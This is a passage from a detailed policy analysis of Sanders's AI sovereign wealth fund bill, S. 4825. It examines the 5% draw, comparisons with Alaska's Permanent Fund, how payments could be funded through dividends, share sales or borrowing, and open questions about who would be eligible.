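4. Subtract the reasonable costs of running the fund.

If the fund's value held steady at $7 trillion, the yearly draw would be $350 billion before running costs, which is the amount Sanders's figure is based on. That would come to $1,023 a person if Congress spent all of it on direct payments.

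Now suppose that AI shares fall by 30% halfway through the year. The fund is worth $7 trillion at the end of each month from October to March and $4.9 trillion at the end of each month from April to September. The calculation becomes:

- (6 × $7 trillion + 6 × $4.9 trillion) ÷ 12 = $5.95 trillion
- $5.95 trillion × 5% = $297.5 billion
- $297.5 billion ÷ 342 million people = about $870 each

If prices stayed at the lower level for the whole of the next fiscal year, the payment would drop again, to about $716. The monthly average therefore delays part of a fall by a year. It uses only month-end values, so a crash on the 10th that reversed by the 31st would have no effect.

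Leaving out the months before the fund held assets matters mainly in the first year. If all the stock arrived in July, only the July, August and September values would count. If the fund were worth $7 trillion in those months, the formula would allow the full $350 billion after less than three months of ownership, although the fund might not have the cash to pay it. If the nine empty months counted as zero, the average would be $1.75 trillion and each person's payment would be $256.

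A fall in a private company's value could take longer to affect the average. The Treasury would not have to revalue unlisted shares more than once a year, so all twelve month-end values could include the same outdated figure.

The formula also uses the average for the fiscal year in which Congress would spend the money, which nobody could know until the year's last day. Congress could rely on an estimate or hold back the payments until the year ended. If it released $350 billion in October and shares then fell as in the example, it would have spent $52.5 billion more than the formula allowed, or about $154 a person. The bill has no procedure for recovering the excess or deducting it from the next year's draw.

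Running costs would probably be small. The U.S. Senate text caps Commission staff pay at a federal salary level but does not limit the number of staff. For comparison, the corporation that manages Alaska's fund had a $26 million operating budget, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *September 2 2026 APFC Board of Trustees Regular Meeting Packet* (2026). That is about 0.03% of the fund's value. At the same rate, a $7 trillion fund would cost about $2 billion a year to run, which would reduce each payment by $6.

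### A one-year average or a five-year average

Alaska's yearly draw changes more slowly because it uses a longer average. The state takes 5% of the fund's average value over "the first five of the preceding six fiscal years", according to FindLaw's *Alaska Statutes Title 37. Public Finance § 37.13.140. Income*. Skipping the most recent year lets lawmakers know the figure before they write the budget.

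The table applies a five-year average to the 30% fall described above. It assumes the fund was worth $7 trillion for at least four years before the fall and that prices never recover. To keep the comparison simple, it does not skip a year as Alaska does.

| Year | Fund's average value | Payment under the bill's one-year average | Payment under a five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $7 trillion | $1,023 | $1,023 |
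| 1 (prices fall halfway through) | $5.95 trillion | $870 | $993 |
| 2 | $4.9 trillion | $716 | $931 |
| 3 | $4.9 trillion | $716 | $870 |
| 4 | $4.9 trillion | $716 | $808 |
| 5 | $4.9 trillion | $716 | $747 |
| 6 | $4.9 trillion | $716 | $716 |

Both rules end at the same payment, but the longer average would give households six years instead of two to adjust. Its largest one-year cut would be about $60, compared with more than $150 under the bill.

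In the second year, the five-year rule would let Congress draw $318.5 billion, or 6.5%, from a fund worth $4.9 trillion. Drawing that much would keep payments smoother but leave less in the fund to benefit from a recovery.

A long average also delays the effect of investment gains. After Alaska's fund had a record year in 2021, the state's legislative finance director, Alexei Painter, expected the gain to take a few years to show up in the annual draw, according to the Juneau Empire's *Permanent fund earnings were record-breaking, but annual draws are average*. If AI shares rose as quickly as Sanders hopes, the bill's one-year average would pass the gains on sooner than a longer average would.

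The case for a longer average seems stronger for Sanders's fund than for Alaska's, because the federal fund would depend on a single industry, while Alaska's can spread its money across many kinds of investment. The federal fund would start without a five-year record, but Congress could average the years available until there were five.

The 5% rate is also debatable. In May 2026, the trustees of Alaska's fund discussed a state senator's proposal to cut the draw to 4.5%, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's meeting packet. Norway limits lawmakers to 3% of its fund a year, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill*. If the fund held $7 trillion, a 4.5% draw would pay $921 a person and a 3% draw would pay $614. Lower rates leave more in the fund for later years.

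### Would the payment rise?

Sanders told reporters that the payment would probably go up as AI prospered. Any increase would depend on the fund's total return, meaning the dividends it received as a shareholder plus any rise in the value of its shares.

If Congress took the full 5% every year, the fund would have to earn 5% to stay the same size. It would also have to grow by about 0.5% a year to keep up with a population that is gaining 1.8 million people annually. A total return of about 5.5% would hold each person's payment steady in dollars, and a higher return would raise it.

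| Result for the payment | Total return needed each year, before the draw |
|---|---|
| Stays at $1,023 | About 5.5% |
| Keeps up with prices that rise 3% a year | About 8.5% |
| Doubles in ten years | About 12.7% |

Alaska's fund gives some idea of how demanding these returns are. It earned 8.08% a year over the ten years to June 2025, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation. At that rate, Sanders's payment would rise from $1,023 to about $1,315 over a decade. But if prices rose 3% a year, it would buy slightly less than it did at the start. At a return of 4% a year, the payment would fall to about $878 even before inflation.

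The managers of Alaska's fund aim for a return of 5% plus inflation, because with a lower return the yearly draw gradually reduces the fund's buying power. They missed that target over the first five years after the draw became law, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money-losing year but withdrawals still exceed earnings*. Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation figures show that by December 2025 they had beaten it over one, three, ten and 42 years, but that list does not include the five-year period.

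AI shares could earn far more than a diversified fund, or far less. The problem with Sanders's prediction is that share prices already include the growth investors expect, so AI companies could become "more prosperous" without the payment rising quickly. A company whose profits triple may be a poor investment if its buyers paid for a fivefold increase. For the payment to rise quickly, AI companies would have to do better than the market expected when the fund received their shares.

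The fund could also grow without a high return on its existing shares, because it would receive stock from newly taxable companies and from companies already in the fund that issued more shares. A steady supply of new AI firms could therefore raise the payment even if older firms stagnated, although some new firms would take business from those already in the fund.

The payment could plausibly rise gradually in dollars, but an increase in its purchasing power is much less certain. Both increases depend on Congress spending the same share of the draw on payments each year.

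### Why Congress would have to vote again

Under the bill, the 5% draw is only "authorized to be appropriated", so paying it out would require a later law.

An authorization of appropriations is meant only as guidance on how much an activity should receive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process*. Congress can authorize an amount for a program and then appropriate less, or nothing.

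The bill uses stronger language for the stock going into the fund than for the payments. Under section 9512(b), the shares collected through the tax, and any income from them, are "hereby transferred" to the fund with no further vote. The bill could have made the payments equally automatic by providing that 5% of the fund was "hereby appropriated" each year.

The bill refers to an "appropriations Act or law", so the later law could take two forms. Congress could set the amount every year in its regular spending bills, which would make the payment part of each year's budget negotiations. Or it could pass a permanent appropriation, as it has for Social Security benefits, and the payments would continue unless a later Congress changed the law. People could plan around a permanent payment much more easily. Either version would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

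A future Congress could also take more than 5% of the fund. An appropriation that no earlier law authorized "in effect, carries its own authorization", according to a Government Accountability Office opinion quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*. Congress often makes such appropriations. The Congressional Budget Office linked $461 billion of appropriations for 2022 to expired authorizations. House and Senate rules let members object to unauthorized spending, but each chamber can waive its rules. A Congress that wanted larger checks before an election could vote to take 8% of the fund, which would pay about $1,637 a person that year and leave less for later years.

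The bill summary from Sanders's office makes this point less clear by suggesting that the transfer would be automatic. It says the fund "would pay out an annual dividend of 5% of its value" and, in the section-by-section account, that the fund "will distribute" the money to the Treasury.

Roll Call correctly reported that the bill "would authorize annual appropriations" of 5% of the stock's average market value. Axios went further than the summary and reported that the fund "would pay out a 5% annual dividend directly to Americans". That treats the withdrawal as automatic and leaves out the public services that could share the money.

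### Dividing the draw between payments and services

Congress would also have to decide how much of the money to pay people directly, because the bill does not set aside a share for payments or for any of the public services it allows the money to fund.

The bill's list of uses joins payments and services with "and", so someone could argue that Congress must fund at least some of each. Even on that reading, a payment of $10 would satisfy the bill. The same sentence of the bill lets Congress decide the details, in "such manner as Congress may provide", and a later spending law could override the list.

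The table shows the payment per person for different splits, ignoring running costs.

| Share of the draw spent on payments | Fund averages $7 trillion | Fund averages $5.95 trillion | Fund averages $4.9 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,023 | $870 | $716 |
| 75% | $768 | $652 | $537 |
| 50% | $512 | $435 | $358 |
| 25% | $256 | $217 | $179 |

An even split combined with a full year at the lower share prices would leave $358, about a third of the advertised amount.

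Sanders wants the fund to pay for dividends first and services later, but the bill does not require that order, so Congress could fund services first. The bill also sets no default payment, so if lawmakers could not agree on how to split the money between the two, it would stay in the fund.

Setting the amount would be difficult because larger checks would leave less of the $350 billion draw for hospitals, schools and housing programs. Alaska has argued for years about how to divide money between dividend checks and public services.

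### Alaska's experience

Alaska's yearly payments have varied widely, as the table shows.

| Year | Total payment | Permanent Fund dividend | Energy relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 | $2,622 | $662 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | $1,312 | None |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $1,403.83 | $298.17 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | $1,000 | None |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $1,000 | $200 |

The findings in Sanders's bill list the full totals for 2022 through 2025 as dividends. But part of the money in 2022 and 2024 was a separate energy relief payment, as the breakdown in the Juneau Empire's *This year’s Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702* shows. The 2024 relief payment came from surplus oil revenue, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024).

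The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists the total dividend for 2026. According to KSTK (2026), the total includes a $200 supplement that distributed higher oil revenue caused by the US-Iran war. Without the supplement, the dividend was the same as in 2025.

Alaska's dividend fell from $1,403.83 in 2024 to $1,000 in 2025 because lawmakers gave residents a smaller share of the state's draw from its Permanent Fund. The draw itself rose, from $3.7 billion in the budget year that paid for the 2024 dividend to $3.8 billion in the next. Lawmakers had divided the 2024 draw 75% to services and 25% to dividends, according to the Petersburg Pilot. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) put the expected cost of the 2025 dividend at $685.3 million, which is about 18% of the draw.

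If Congress paid out the same share of the annual draw as Alaska did in 2025, Sanders's $7 trillion fund would pay each American about $185. The comparison is inexact because Alaska depends on its fund far more than the federal government would. Alaska's draw provides more than 66% of the state's general fund revenue, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. A $350 billion draw would be a much smaller part of the federal budget, so Congress might feel less pressure to divert money from dividends, though large federal deficits would still give it a reason to do so.

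Politics also affects the amount. The Juneau Empire found that since 2020, Alaska's lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. In April of 2026, another election year, the state House voted 21 to 19 for a budget with a $1,500 dividend (Smith, 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*). The next month, negotiators from the two chambers settled on $1,000 plus the energy payment.

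### A formula that lawmakers may ignore

Unlike Alaska's law, Sanders's bill has no formula for setting the dividend. Alaska's formula takes 21% of its fund's net income over the last five fiscal years, assigns half of that to dividends and divides the result by the number of eligible residents. It would have produced a payment of about $3,800 in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed roughly $3,900, but lawmakers approved $1,000, the smallest dividend in the state's history when adjusted for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

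Alaska's lawmakers can depart from the formula because of a court case that began with the 2016 dividend. That year the legislature followed the formula and approved a transfer of about $1.36 billion. Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut it to $696 million, and the legislature did not override him. Residents received $1,022 each, about half what they had expected.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. Alaska's constitution generally bars the state from dedicating revenue to a particular purpose in advance, because its framers wanted elected officials to weigh all spending each year. The plaintiffs argued that a 1976 amendment had made an exception for the fund's income. The amendment sends that income to the general fund "unless otherwise provided by law", which they read as allowing a law that paid dividends automatically.

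The Alaska Supreme Court rejected the argument in August 2017 in *Wielechowski v. State* (Winfree, 2017). It concluded that the exception covered oil and mineral revenue going into the fund but not income coming out of it. The words "unless otherwise provided by law" let the legislature put the income in a different account but not promise it permanently to dividends. The dividend therefore needs an appropriation, which can be vetoed, and "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

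The ruling applies even though under the dividend law the money "shall" be transferred. Wallace (2025), the legislature's chief counsel, explained in the memo *Permanent fund appropriation language* that lawmakers may appropriate any amount from the fund's earnings each year and divide it as they see fit, and that rewriting the law in mandatory terms would not change this. *Reason* is therefore wrong to describe Alaska's laws as "guaranteeing a payout" to residents.

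The decision rests on Alaska's constitution, so it would not bind a federal fund. Like Alaska's constitution, the US Constitution requires an appropriation before money leaves the treasury, but it has no general ban on dedicating revenue to a particular purpose, and Congress can make an appropriation permanent. A US president, unlike Alaska's governor, cannot cut one item from a spending bill and sign the rest.

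Congress could give Americans a more secure payment than Alaskans have, but it would have to replace "authorized to be appropriated" with a permanent appropriation and write a rule for each person's share. As introduced, S. 4825 leaves the payment to the same kind of budget bargaining that sets Alaska's and, unlike Alaska law, contains no formula for the amount.

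## Where the cash would come from

Even a permanent appropriation would only authorize the government to spend the 5% draw. It would not supply the cash, because the fund would hold shares. If Congress appropriated $350 billion from a fund that had $25 billion in cash, the full payments could not go out without another $325 billion in cash. Axios noticed this problem when Sanders released the bill, which does not explain how the fund would provide the 5% each year.

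### Whether the fund could sell its shares

The U.S. Senate text has a clause about selling the fund's stock, which would be the obvious way to raise cash. Headed "Preservation of equity interests", it provides that no distribution or appropriation from the fund "shall require the sale or other disposition of" its shares. Roll Call reported that the fund "would not be allowed to sell the stocks", and Axios also described sales as prohibited.

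The bill's wording stops a payment from forcing the fund to sell assets, but it does not mention sales that the Commission, as the fund's manager, makes by choice. The drafters wrote a flat ban when they wanted one, as in the next paragraph, which provides that no money in the fund "may be used" to rescue a failing AI company.

Two other provisions seem to allow the fund to sell shares. The fund would receive "any income or gain" from its shares, and a gain usually means profit from a sale. The Commission's costs would come out of the fund's "assets and income", and at first the fund's only assets would be shares.

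Still, the bill never expressly gives the Commission the power to sell shares. It also directs the Commission to pursue goals such as worker welfare and public safety, which would mostly depend on keeping the shares' voting rights. The most natural reading is that the Commission could sell shares but nobody could force it to.

It is also unclear what "require" covers. A fund with $25 billion in cash could not pay a $350 billion appropriation without selling assets, even if the appropriation did not mention a sale. If that counts as requiring a sale, the clause limits each year's payments to the cash the fund already has. If "require" covers only a direct order to sell, the appropriation would be valid, but the Commission could still refuse to sell, which would limit payments to the same amount. Congress could remove the doubt by writing an exception into the later spending law.

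### Sanders's answer

Sanders told reporters that the money would come from shareholder dividends. When someone asked what would happen if AI companies kept making no profit, he replied, "We will see what happens," according to Munis. He also repeated that the stock would be free.

That does not explain how the government would pay people in a year when the companies paid little or nothing to their shareholders.

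A profitable company doesn't have to pay a dividend either. Amazon lost money in its early years, then became one of the most profitable companies in the world, but it has never paid one. *Sharing the Algorithm* cites Amazon and Uber as technology firms that owed little income tax until they dominated their markets. It argues that a tax paid in stock avoids that delay because the public gets its stake at once. But if the checks depend on dividends, people could wait longer for cash than they would under an income tax, which a company owes as soon as it has taxable profits.

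The fund would own only half the shares, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for it to receive $350 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

### What the companies pay now

Nvidia pays a quarterly dividend of 25 cents a share, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The same report gives quarterly net income of $65.3 billion, or $2.70 a share, which implies about 24.2 billion shares. Nvidia therefore pays about $24 billion a year in dividends.

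The table compares that figure with approximate payments by the other large companies the bill would probably cover. Their dividends are based on the rates in force at the start of 2026, and the listed companies' market values are from about the end of 2025. Dividend yield is a company's yearly dividends divided by its market value.

| Company | Market value | Yearly dividends | Dividend yield |
|---|---|---|---|
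| Nvidia | $4.5 trillion | $24 billion | 0.5% |
| Alphabet | $3.8 trillion | $10 billion | 0.3% |
| Microsoft | $3.6 trillion | $27 billion | 0.8% |
| Amazon | $2.5 trillion | None | 0% |
| Meta | $1.7 trillion | $5 billion | 0.3% |
| Broadcom | $1.6 trillion | $12 billion | 0.8% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | $4.0 trillion | None | 0% |
| Total | $21.7 trillion | $78 billion | 0.4% |

The fund's half of the $78 billion in dividends would be $39 billion, or about $114 for each American. But these companies are together worth far more than the $14 trillion used in Sanders's estimate. Counting only a third of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta lowers the total value to $14 trillion and the dividends to about $50 billion. The fund would then receive $25 billion, or about $73 per person.

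A simpler calculation gives a similar result. A $7 trillion fund with a dividend yield of 0.5% would receive $35 billion a year, or about $102 a person. By any of these estimates, dividends at their present level would cover roughly a tenth of the advertised payment.

The estimate for the large technology companies is the least reliable, because advertising, office software and other established businesses help pay for their dividends. After the breakup that the bill requires, a separate AI company would set its own dividend policy and might spend the money on data centers instead. Nvidia's contribution is easier to estimate because data center products bring in about 93% of its revenue. Half of its current dividend is worth about $35 a person.

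Nvidia's payment to the fund could also double if the company kept its dividend at 25 cents a share each quarter. The stock tax would double the number of shares, so Nvidia's total dividends would rise from about $24 billion a year to about $48 billion. The fund would receive half of that, $24 billion, or $71 a person. The figures above assume instead that each company would keep its total spending on dividends the same and halve the amount per share.

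### Why buybacks would bring in nothing

Large technology companies return much of their spare cash to shareholders by buying back their own shares. Shareholders who sell get cash, while those who keep their shares get none but own a larger fraction of the company because fewer shares remain.

Suppose a company is worth $200 and has 200 shares, half of them in the fund. It has $20 to return to its owners and can buy back shares at $1 each.

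| What happens | Cash for the fund | Fund's shares afterward | Value of the fund's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays a $20 dividend | $10 | 100 of 200 (50%) | $90 |
| The company buys back 20 shares, none from the fund | None | 100 of 180 (55.6%) | $100 |
| The company buys back 20 shares, 10 of them from the fund | $10 | 90 of 180 (50%) | $90 |

The fund ends up with a total of $100 in cash and shares in every case, so a buyback does not make it poorer. But if the fund never sold shares, a buyback would give it no additional cash for payments.

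Buybacks are much larger than dividends at some of these companies. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Xinhua. At 25 cents a share, dividends would account for about $6 billion of that, leaving about $22 billion for buybacks. Nvidia's board has authorized another $227.3 billion in buybacks.

If the Commission were free to sell, it could supply half the shares Nvidia buys back each time. The fund's stake would stay at 50%, and the fund would collect about $44 billion a year at the latest quarterly rate. Together with dividends, Nvidia would provide $56 billion a year, or about $164 a person. This kind of sale would disadvantage the fund least because it would lose no voting power relative to the other owners. Under the reading in Roll Call and Axios, the bill would forbid such sales.

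A fund that kept its shares during buybacks would gradually become a majority owner. The bill has no rule for returning shares when a buyback lifts the fund's stake above half, so the American Action Forum is mistaken in saying that the government's stake would be "permanently fixed at 50 percent".

The economist Dean Baker has proposed a different kind of public stake that would avoid the buyback problem. In a column for CEPR, a left-leaning research institute in Washington, he suggested that all corporations pay their income tax in non-voting shares, which would get the same dividends and buyback terms as other shares. The government would then receive cash whether a company paid its shareholders through dividends or buybacks, but would get nothing from a company that did neither.

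### Using the fund's votes to raise dividends

A board can raise a dividend quickly when it wants to. Nvidia paid a quarterly dividend of one cent a share in December 2025, and within a year the rate was 25 times higher. The Commission might try to get similar increases from other companies.

The Commission could not directly order a company to pay a larger dividend. A company's board of directors declares its dividends, and shareholders only elect the board. The Commission would have to elect enough directors who favored a larger payout.

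The fund would hold exactly half the votes, so if every other shareholder opposed its candidates, the result would be a tie. But some shareholders never vote, so the fund would usually cast most of the votes and could elect most of the board. This would take more than one annual meeting at companies that elect only some directors each year. Founders whose shares carry extra votes could not easily outvote the fund, because it would hold half of those shares too.

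The law professors behind the stock tax did not design it to give the government that much power. *Sharing the Algorithm* rules out a controlling stake. The 50% figure came from Sanders, and Bearer-Friend said in GW Today's *Ask a GW Expert* that he and Polcz had never specified a tax rate.

Even with control of a company's board, the fund would face some legal limits on dividends. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a company can generally pay dividends only from recent profits or from its surplus, which is roughly its assets minus its debts and stated capital. The bill would protect the fund's directors from lawsuits when they put its public goals ahead of a company's financial interests. Those goals don't include sending money to Americans, but they do include "financial solvency", which could be a reason to keep cash in the company.

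The fund's directors might not need that protection. In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971), a minority shareholder complained that a parent company in need of cash had made its subsidiary pay out more in dividends than the subsidiary earned. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the dividends because the minority shareholders had received their proportionate share. Private owners of an AI company would likewise receive the same amount per share as the fund.

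Some of the other shareholders would welcome dividends. *Sharing the Algorithm* points out that those with the same kind of stock would share the public's interest in keeping payouts going. That would make it easier to campaign for dividends, but paying them would also send $350 billion a year to the existing owners, including the billionaires whose wealth Sanders wants to limit. Income tax would recover only part of that money.

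Requiring AI labs to make payouts might also conflict with the bill's ban on the Commission using its votes in a way that "has the effect of coordinating" rival companies' competitive conduct. If the Commission made every AI lab pay out 5% of its value, the labs would all have less to spend on new models and data centers, and a rival or a customer could argue that the government had coordinated their investment.

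### What larger dividends would cost

To pay $700 billion a year, companies worth a combined $14 trillion would have to pay out 5% of their value annually. Nvidia's share, based on its value at the end of 2025, would be $225 billion. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia earns about $261 billion a year, so it could pay this amount if it gave up its buybacks and most of its retained profit. If Nvidia paid out all of that profit, the fund would receive $131 billion, or $382 for each American.

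Nvidia has other uses for its cash. Its supply commitments (purchases it has promised to make) rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales will probably cover many of those purchases, but a company with large fixed commitments needs a reserve in case its customers cut back.

The AI labs would have much more trouble raising the cash. The three in the table would have to provide about $200 billion of the $700 billion. Munis reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable, and CEPR described SpaceX as losing billions of dollars a year despite a market value above $2 trillion.

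A lab without profits could pay a dividend only from its reserves or by borrowing, selling assets or selling new shares. It would have to raise $2 to deliver $1 to the fund, since the other dollar would go to its private owners. If it sold shares, the dividends would come from new investors' money instead of AI earnings, and the lab would also owe the Treasury a free share for each one sold.

The opinion site UnHerd put the AI sector's total revenue at roughly $400 billion, which would not cover $700 billion in dividends even if the companies had no expenses. That revenue estimate looks low now, because Nvidia alone took in $115.8 billion in its latest quarter. But adding up AI companies' revenues can overstate the cash available for dividends, since Nvidia's revenue is largely other companies' spending on AI.

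The fund could not count on large dividends from every company at once. Cloud companies and labs buy Nvidia's chips. If the Commission made them pay out more, they would probably buy fewer chips, and Nvidia's profits would fall. A forced increase could raise several companies' dividends for a few years while reducing the income that supports Nvidia's dividend, the largest.

Someone who wants AI development to slow down might accept that. It would be harder to reconcile with Sanders's prediction that payments will rise as AI companies prosper, because those companies expect to grow through investment.

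### Selling shares

Schena writes that a government can gain from owning stock by receiving dividends or by selling at a profit. Bearer-Friend and Polcz favor using both. In their essay for the Law and Political Economy (LPE) Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, they argue that a 50% stake is so large that the government could regularly sell shares without weakening the fund's influence over companies.

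This differs from their earlier article, which proposed that the fund not trade its shares, since it would need them for corporate governance. The larger stake partly explains the change. A fund with 10% of a company loses much of its influence if it sells half its shares, but a fund with 50% can sell half and may still be the largest shareholder.

Their claim is true for the first few years but not indefinitely. If dividends provided $25 billion of a $350 billion draw, the fund would have to sell $325 billion of stock, or about 4.6% of its shares. Selling that proportion every year would reduce a 50% stake to about 39% after five years, 31% after ten and 19% after twenty. The tax on newly issued stock would not replace the shares the fund had sold.

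Higher dividends would slow this decline. The fund could also sell ordinary shares first and keep the ones with extra votes. Higher share prices would not slow the decline, because the draw is a percentage of the fund's value. If prices doubled, the fund would sell the same proportion of its shares for twice as much money.

The sales could lower share prices, since investors would have to buy about $81 billion of AI stock from the government each quarter. Nvidia's buybacks, at $22 billion a quarter, would absorb only part of that. Steady sales announced in advance would probably lower prices less than sudden ones, but buyers would still expect the government to sell a large amount every year. The fund could not sell a private company's shares on a stock exchange, so it would have to negotiate a price with willing investors.

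Sanders's fund would receive new shares over time but no regular supply of new cash. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) contrasts it in this respect with the funds of Alaska and Norway, which receive oil money.

Norway keeps its strategic stakes in particular companies separate from its sovereign wealth fund. The People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank that defends Sanders's plan, notes that the state owns 67% of the energy company Equinor and about 54% of the telecommunications company Telenor through a portfolio of state-owned enterprises. The sovereign wealth fund holds diversified investments for financial return. The think tank considers Sanders's plan closer to the state-owned enterprises, though it calls the point a "pedantic" quibble. The difference affects whether the government can raise cash by selling shares.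 A government holds strategic shares for their votes and has good reason not to sell them, but it can sell a small part of a diversified portfolio every year without giving up control of any company.

Sanders wants the fund to pay Americans from the same shares that give it half of each company. The companies could pay the fund a large dividend, but they would then have less cash to invest. The fund could instead sell shares, which would not use the companies' cash but would reduce its stake below half. The Commission would have to accept one of these drawbacks or make much smaller payments.

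### Borrowing against the shares

Borrowing against its shares would let the fund raise cash and keep its votes. *Sharing the Algorithm* suggested this approach for a public fund, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz wrote in their later essay that the stock could support general government borrowing.

The difficulty is repaying the loans. If the government borrowed $325 billion a year at 4% interest and added the interest to the debt, it would owe about $3.9 trillion after ten years. If share prices had not risen, that would be more than half the value of a $7 trillion fund. Borrowing works only if the shares earn more than the interest rate over time; otherwise the government would bear the loss. Sanders's assurance that the public can't lose money on stock it received for free would no longer hold.

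Using the shares as collateral would add little, because the federal government can already borrow cheaply without it. A lender might also demand repayment or seize the shares after a crash, when they would sell for the least. The bill does not authorize the Commission to borrow, and pledging shares might raise the question of whether the fund had agreed to an "other disposition" of them.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz also mention derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. For example, the fund could charge investors a fee for the right to buy some of its Nvidia shares at a set price above today's. If the market price stayed below the set price, the fund would keep both the fee and the shares. If the market price rose above it, the fund would have to sell at the set price and miss the rest of the gain. Such contracts could raise some cash, but partly by selling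 the fund's future growth.

### Paying from general revenue

Congress could also leave the shares alone and pay people from the government's general funds, which come mostly from taxes and borrowing. The bill doesn't prevent this. The $1,000 payments would cost about $342 billion a year, close to a fifth of the roughly $1.8 trillion federal deficit in fiscal 2025. They would no longer depend on AI companies' dividends, but they would also no longer be a direct share of AI wealth.

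The labor journalist Hamilton Nolan argues in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous* that the government does not need the fund to pay dividends. It issues the dollar, so it creates the money Congress votes to spend, as it did during the Covid pandemic. Nolan sees inflation as the real limit, because prices rise when government spending creates more demand than the economy can meet with goods and services.

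Nolan borrows a comparison from the economist Stephanie Kelton, a former adviser to Sanders. She wrote that a football stadium doesn't need to store up points before a game, and an airline doesn't need a reserve of frequent-flyer miles before it awards them. *Critiquing Bernie's Sovereign Wealth Fund Proposal from the MMT Perspective* (Keenan, 2026) identifies this as an argument from modern monetary theory, the school of economics that Kelton helped popularize.

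Nolan is right that Congress could pay everyone $1,000 even if dividends fell short. The government sent larger payments in 2020 and 2021 without a wealth fund. The bill's sale clause limits only what the fund must do, so Congress could still use money from elsewhere.

But by his own test, inflation, it matters where the money comes from. If Congress sent out $342 billion without taking money from anyone else, households would have more to spend while the supply of goods stayed the same. If AI companies paid for it by building fewer data centers, they would use less electricity, equipment and labor, which would offset part of the extra demand. Selling shares would probably offset less, because the investors who bought them would mostly use savings they had not planned to spend on goods. Nolan's preferred policy of taxing AI companies could also reduce demand, and it would raise cash without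 the government having to sell anything.

The economist Baker reaches a similar conclusion without relying on modern monetary theory. In *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he prefers a higher and better-enforced corporate income tax on all companies. But he would collect it in non-voting shares, so the government would still have to wait for dividends or buybacks before it had money to spend.

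Nolan concedes that a dedicated fund might have political value. Workers pay into Social Security and so believe they have earned its benefits, which makes the program hard to cut. People might likewise defend a payment from a fund they jointly own. Alaska's experience only partly supports this, since residents' attachment to their dividend has preserved it but has not stopped lawmakers from reducing it.

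He worries more that the fund would give Americans an "investor mentality". AI companies may profit by replacing workers or weakening labor's bargaining power. People who expected a check from those profits might become less willing to regulate the companies, even though Congress could have paid people without the fund.

Supporters of the bill reply that raising money is only one of its purposes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also want to redistribute wealth and give the public power over AI companies, and neither aim depends on whether the government needs money. The People's Policy Project argues that ownership lets officials act faster and more precisely than regulation does. It also argues that a government owner doesn't have to pursue profit. Equinor makes large profits, while the US Postal Service and Sweden's Samhall break even or lose money because they serve other goals.

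These replies answer Nolan's claim that the fund is unnecessary better than they answer his worry about voters. The Commission's directors could put safety ahead of profit, but if the payments depended on dividends, each such decision might shrink the next check and give recipients a reason to object. Paying a fixed amount from general revenue would weaken that reason, because a company could then forgo profits for safety without reducing anyone's payment that year.

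## Who would be eligible

S. 4825 leaves eligibility for payments to the later law that would release the money. It has no rule on age, citizenship, residence or income.

The only guidance on eligibility is one sentence in the U.S. Senate text, which directs the money toward "direct payments to the American people" and toward a decent standard of living for "every man, woman and child in the United States".

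"The American people" and "every man, woman and child in the United States" cover different groups. The first could mean citizens, wherever they live, or everyone who lives in the country. The second depends on where a person is, so it includes a Canadian engineer in Seattle but not an American retiree in Portugal. It also expressly includes children. But it describes whose living standards the money should secure, with help such as health care and housing, rather than who would get checks. A law that paid only adult citizens could still fit that description.

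The bill would place this sentence in the Internal Revenue Code, which normally defines the "United States" as the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Under that definition, the second phrase leaves out Puerto Rico and the other territories, although most of their 3.5 million residents are US citizens.

Sanders's other documents do not make clear who would be eligible. In its press release, his office promises money to "everyone in America", which suggests all residents. Its bill summary again refers to "the American people" and cites Alaska's payment "to every Alaskan", although Alaska does not pay every resident.

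The office probably counted children in its figure of "more than $1,000." That figure fits a payment to all residents, at $1,024 each, or to all citizens, at about $1,100, but an adults-only payment would have been nearly $1,300.

News outlets described the recipients differently. Gizmodo and Roll Call wrote that the money would go to "taxpayers", although Roll Call also gave the amount "per person". De Boer wrote "every American citizen" in *Bernie Sanders New AI Bill Could Give Americans $1,000 Every Year*. "Taxpayers" is the most misleading term, because most children and many retirees and low-paid workers owe no federal income tax. Neither the bill nor the press release limits payments to taxpayers or citizens.

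Sanders's office does not appear to have clarified who would be eligible. When NPR asked Sanders how much $1,000 for every American would help if AI permanently changed the economy, he replied that public representation on company boards was "the more important point" and did not discuss eligibility.

### What a later law would have to settle

Congress would have to answer at least seven questions:

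- Would children get the same amount as adults, and who would receive their money?
- Which noncitizens would qualify?
- Would Americans living abroad qualify?
- Would residents of Puerto Rico and the other territories qualify?
- Would prisoners qualify?
- Would there be an income limit?
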